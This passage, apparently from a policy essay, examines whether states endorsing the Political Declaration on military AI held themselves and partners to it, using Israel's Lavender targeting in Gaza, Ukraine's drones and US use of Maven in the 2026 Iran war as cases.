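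If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review the whole list in about five working weeks.

The IDF denied using AI to identify terrorists and described its information systems as tools for analysts. It later said such tools had "minimised collateral damage", and an intelligence official said an officer must approve every recommendation, according to the NZ Herald. These replies do not fully contradict the anonymous officers, because a list that ranks people is a tool for analysts and a 20-second approval is still an approval. The accounts differ mainly over how much checking took place, which outsiders cannot determine without the army's records.

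RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that the Israeli army had a way to correct the Lavender model while using it. Lacking one would fall short of the Political Declaration's measure on testing systems throughout their lives. But Israel had not endorsed the Declaration when officers described Lavender, so it had not broken a commitment.

The complaint about excusing partners fits the evidence better. In December 2023, a British MP asked whether the government had discussed reports of AI targeting with Israel. Rutley (2023), replying for the Foreign Office in *Gaza*, said that ministers had stressed humanitarian law and that Britain does not comment on intelligence. Asked a similar question in April, Mitchell (2024), in *Gaza*, said only that ministers regularly raised a range of issues. That month the White House was looking into the Lavender story but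 had not verified it, according to Dawn's *US looking at report that Israel used AI to identify bombing targets* (2024).

Ireland came closest to connecting the two subjects. In an answer on Gaza published by its parliament, the Oireachtas (2024), the government said that it had endorsed the Declaration and that Israel must protect civilians, but it did not assess whether Israel's software complied with the Declaration.

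These governments had a reasonable excuse. The laws of war gave them the stronger argument because Israel was bound by those laws but not by the Declaration. However, the Declaration's endorsing states had also promised to promote its measures to other countries, and Israel, a partner that was reportedly approving targets in 20 seconds, was an obvious country to start with. They may have done so privately, which could be why Israel later joined. The war continued for months after that, and no endorsing state appears to have publicly asked Israel how it was carrying out the measures.

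In May 2024 the United States judged Israel's general assurances about its use of American weapons "credible and reliable" despite serious concerns, according to *President Biden Issues Memorandum Requiring Assurances from Recipients of U.S. Military Aid*. That judgement was not specifically about AI, and Washington had paused one arms shipment.

### Ukraine

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists Ukraine's Saker Scout drone among weapons that use AI in critical functions, such as selecting a target. Ukraine's Avengers system searches drone footage for Russian equipment and troops. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that it flags about 12,000 targets a week. That figure comes from a Ukrainian deputy defence minister, who had reason to advertise the system. Public evidence does not show how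 often Ukrainian drones attack without a person approving the target.

Ukraine argued in its submission to the UN that it uses military AI only to defend itself. It also warned that hastily adding immature AI to weapons could kill more civilians, and that relying too much on AI could lead people to lose control of military decisions. An army fighting in lawful self-defence must still test its weapons, since the laws of war apply equally to both sides.

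It is harder to say whether Ukraine has broken the Political Declaration. The Declaration allows autonomous weapons, so a breach would mean skipping a step such as a legal review or a test. Human Rights Watch argues that armies must establish how a system behaves before they use it against people. Ukraine could reply that the Declaration calls for testing throughout a system's life, which includes its use in combat. Neither argument is evidence of what tests Ukraine ran.

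Other endorsing states have treated Ukraine's use of AI as an achievement or a topic for discussion. Ukrinform's *Ukraine among world leaders in battlefield tech development, testing* reports that Ukraine's deputy defence minister told the endorsing states' first meeting, in March 2024, that Ukraine used AI to save lives while Russia used it in drones that destroyed hospitals. DW reports that participants at the Seoul summit discussed Ukraine's drones as a "real-world development". No endorsing state appears to have publicly questioned the drones under the commitments.

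Many of these states support Ukraine, so they had a political reason to say nothing about its drones. They also had less to criticise, because those drones mostly attack soldiers and vehicles near the front, whereas the reports about Lavender described attacks on individuals among a dense civilian population. A government could therefore apply the same standard to both wars and still worry more about Gaza.

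### The war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the clearest test of whether endorsing states keep their promises. The United States wrote the Political Declaration, and Israel had already endorsed it.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how American forces used Maven, a targeting system that NATO has also bought. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted messages into one picture of the battlefield, then recommended targets, the units best placed to attack them and the weapons to use. With Anthropic's Claude built in, it could rank targets by importance, read damage reports after an attack and produce a new list within minutes.

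The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. That total alone does not show that anyone rushed. A single team working around the clock would have had about four minutes per target, but the military has many teams. Much of the detail about Maven comes from a Pentagon official's talk at a conference held by its manufacturer, Palantir. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) describes Maven's exact role as unclear.

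On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that American intelligence maps did not show that this had changed, and that the school had been placed on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said humans would always make the final decision to shoot, according to RTÉ.

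The Pentagon could still have failed to follow the Declaration even if an outdated map and a human mistake were to blame. The Declaration's measures cover the data behind military AI as well as the software, and call for training against automation bias. They also call on states to consider using AI to protect civilians, for example by comparing old maps with recent satellite images. But a terrible result does not prove that the Pentagon neglected these steps. Proof would require records of who checked the map, how they were trained and how long they spent on the target.

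Human Rights Watch's legal argument does not depend on those records. An attacker must take every feasible precaution, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot use a lack of time as an excuse if it caused the shortage by choosing a faster system.

No endorsing government appears to have publicly cited the Declaration over Maven or the Minab strike. Governments may have been more concerned with the war than with its software, and some had similar plans. In 2025, Britain tested Project ASGARD, a prototype meant to reduce the time between finding and attacking a target from hours or days to minutes. Still, many countries had objected to American landmine shipments to Ukraine. The silence over the United States' own AI declaration suggests that its norm is much weaker than the one against landmines.

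### Who decides what is appropriate?

Outsiders could not establish in any of these wars whether an endorsing state had done what the Political Declaration calls for, partly because the declaration is loosely worded. Steene and Jenks explain that a legal review is only one example of an "appropriate" step to keep military AI lawful, and that training soldiers in the laws of war could be another. An army that had never reviewed its targeting software could therefore still claim to comply.

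Israel's 2025 submission to the UN shows how a state can choose among the Declaration's measures. It listed five practical steps for military AI, nearly all in the Declaration's own words, and each contains "appropriate" or "appropriately". It omitted testing, auditable data, training against automation bias and a way to switch systems off. Israel introduced the steps as examples, so it did not reject the other measures, but those it omitted were the most relevant to the reports about Lavender.

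Like the United States, many other states prefer flexible wording. According to Bruun and colleagues, most states in the 2025 CCW talks supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". They had good reason, since a gun that shoots down missiles and a list of suspected militants need different kinds of supervision. But they could not agree on whether the phrase describes a legal duty. Austria and Pakistan argued that humanitarian law already implies such a duty, while the United States considered the phrase only useful guidance. India and Israel questioned whether it would apply throughout design, deployment and use.

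Flexible wording would matter less if someone other than the user judged whether a step was appropriate. The Declaration doesn't provide for outside review, which is why this complaint has the strongest support of the four.

### Who bears the burden?

The United States had a head start in complying with the Declaration. Steene and Jenks illustrate four of its ten measures with existing Pentagon policies, including those on legal compliance and senior review. The United States could meet these four measures without changing its policies, while Liberia, Malawi and San Marino, which also endorsed the Declaration in 2023, might have had to write new ones.

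That burden is probably small in practice. The measures apply only when a state develops, deploys or uses military AI, and there is no penalty for falling behind. The Declaration's supporters also offer training and shared expertise, and Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal were to chair its working groups along with the United States, according to Akin Gump. Funding may be the bigger problem. RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) argues that the Seoul document will achieve little unless countries pay to carry it out.

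This complaint would become more serious if suppliers or allies required compliance as a condition of sales or joint operations. For now, the United States benefits from writing the rules mostly because it prohibited none of the weapons it has or wants. A treaty restricting autonomous weapons would instead burden the United States and Russia much more than states that have no such weapons, which helps explain why both resisted one in Geneva.

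### Do smaller wars weaken norms between great powers?

Kempkey and colleagues argue that uneven restraint in smaller wars could make a war between great powers more likely. Their definition of smaller wars includes those between a great power and a weaker state, so Gaza, Ukraine and Iran all count.

They expect the damage to norms to happen in stages. Armies first try new practices in wars where the rules are weak or missing. These practices include using autonomous weapons, spreading AI-generated disinformation and giving AI-enabled weapons to armed groups. As more armies adopt a practice, it starts to seem normal, which leaves great powers with fewer shared limits in a crisis. This can happen faster than diplomats can write a treaty.

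Kempkey and colleagues' model multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis becomes a war, then by an "instability effect" for smaller wars. An effect of 1 means that smaller wars make no difference. If weakened norms and other consequences of smaller wars raised it to 1.2, the risk of a great-power war would rise by a fifth. They do not estimate the effect but think it is probably above 1, though they are less sure by how much. They also note that norms sometimes survive violations and that dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War never led to direct war between the superpowers.

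The paper's evidence that weapons and methods spread is stronger than its evidence that norms weaken. Armies elsewhere put more money into autonomous systems after watching Ukraine, but they may simply have learned that drones work. The paper relies on general research for the effect on norms, including a study of American policy on torture. It gives no example of a great power justifying its use of military AI by pointing to an earlier, smaller war.

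The Iran war is not an example of this either. American targeting there raised many of the same worries as Israel's in Gaza, but the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, long before the Gaza war. American officials also defended the targeting by saying that humans made the decisions, not by citing Israel as a precedent. A future government could still cite both wars, and could do so more easily because other endorsing states stayed silent. That danger is plausible, but no one has yet shown it happening.

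### Can a broken promise still be useful?

Defenders of the commitments can reply that accusing a state of hypocrisy strengthens a norm, because the accusation only makes sense if both sides accept the standard. The militaries' answers give this some support. The IDF stressed that an officer approves every target, Cooper said much the same about Iran, and neither claimed that a machine should be free to choose whom to kill.

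But the IDF gave its answer before Israel had endorsed any commitment on military AI, so the expectation of human control does not seem to come from the commitments. Critics also appealed mostly to humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch warns that the language of "responsibility" may obscure what the law already requires. The accusations may therefore be strengthening the law more than they strengthen the Political Declaration.

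Even imperfect compliance may save lives. If Lavender's list did contain 3,700 errors, a second check that caught half of them would have removed 1,850 people from the list. Twenty officers spending ten minutes on each name could have finished the check in about 39 eight-hour days. These numbers are illustrative, and an officer who trusted the software too much would catch far fewer errors. No published study compares civilian deaths caused by armies that follow the measures with those caused by armies that do not, and the IDF gave no figures that others could check to support its claim that it had reduced collateral damage.

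The most practical response is to replace self-assessment with shared tests and public reporting. Human Rights Watch recommends that states develop common practices for testing, legal review, auditing and reviewing attacks afterwards, and that they stop basing targeting decisions on AI until better safeguards exist. NATO could be a good place to start because its members already share a version of Maven. The American audit of the Pentagon's AI projects suggests that investigators outside a defence ministry can publish useful findings without exposing secrets.

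Shared tests would have limits. Human Rights Watch points out that tests and simulations only partly show how an AI system will behave, and that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. An ally could pass a shared test and still give its officers too little time to check targets, so the reports would also have to cover how the army used the system.

Voluntary reporting has a discouraging precedent. A non-binding declaration adopted in Dublin in 2022 commits states to protect civilians better from explosive weapons in populated areas. When the Explosive Weapons Monitor (2025) surveyed the endorsing states on how they had carried it out, just over a third responded, and their answers were self-reported.
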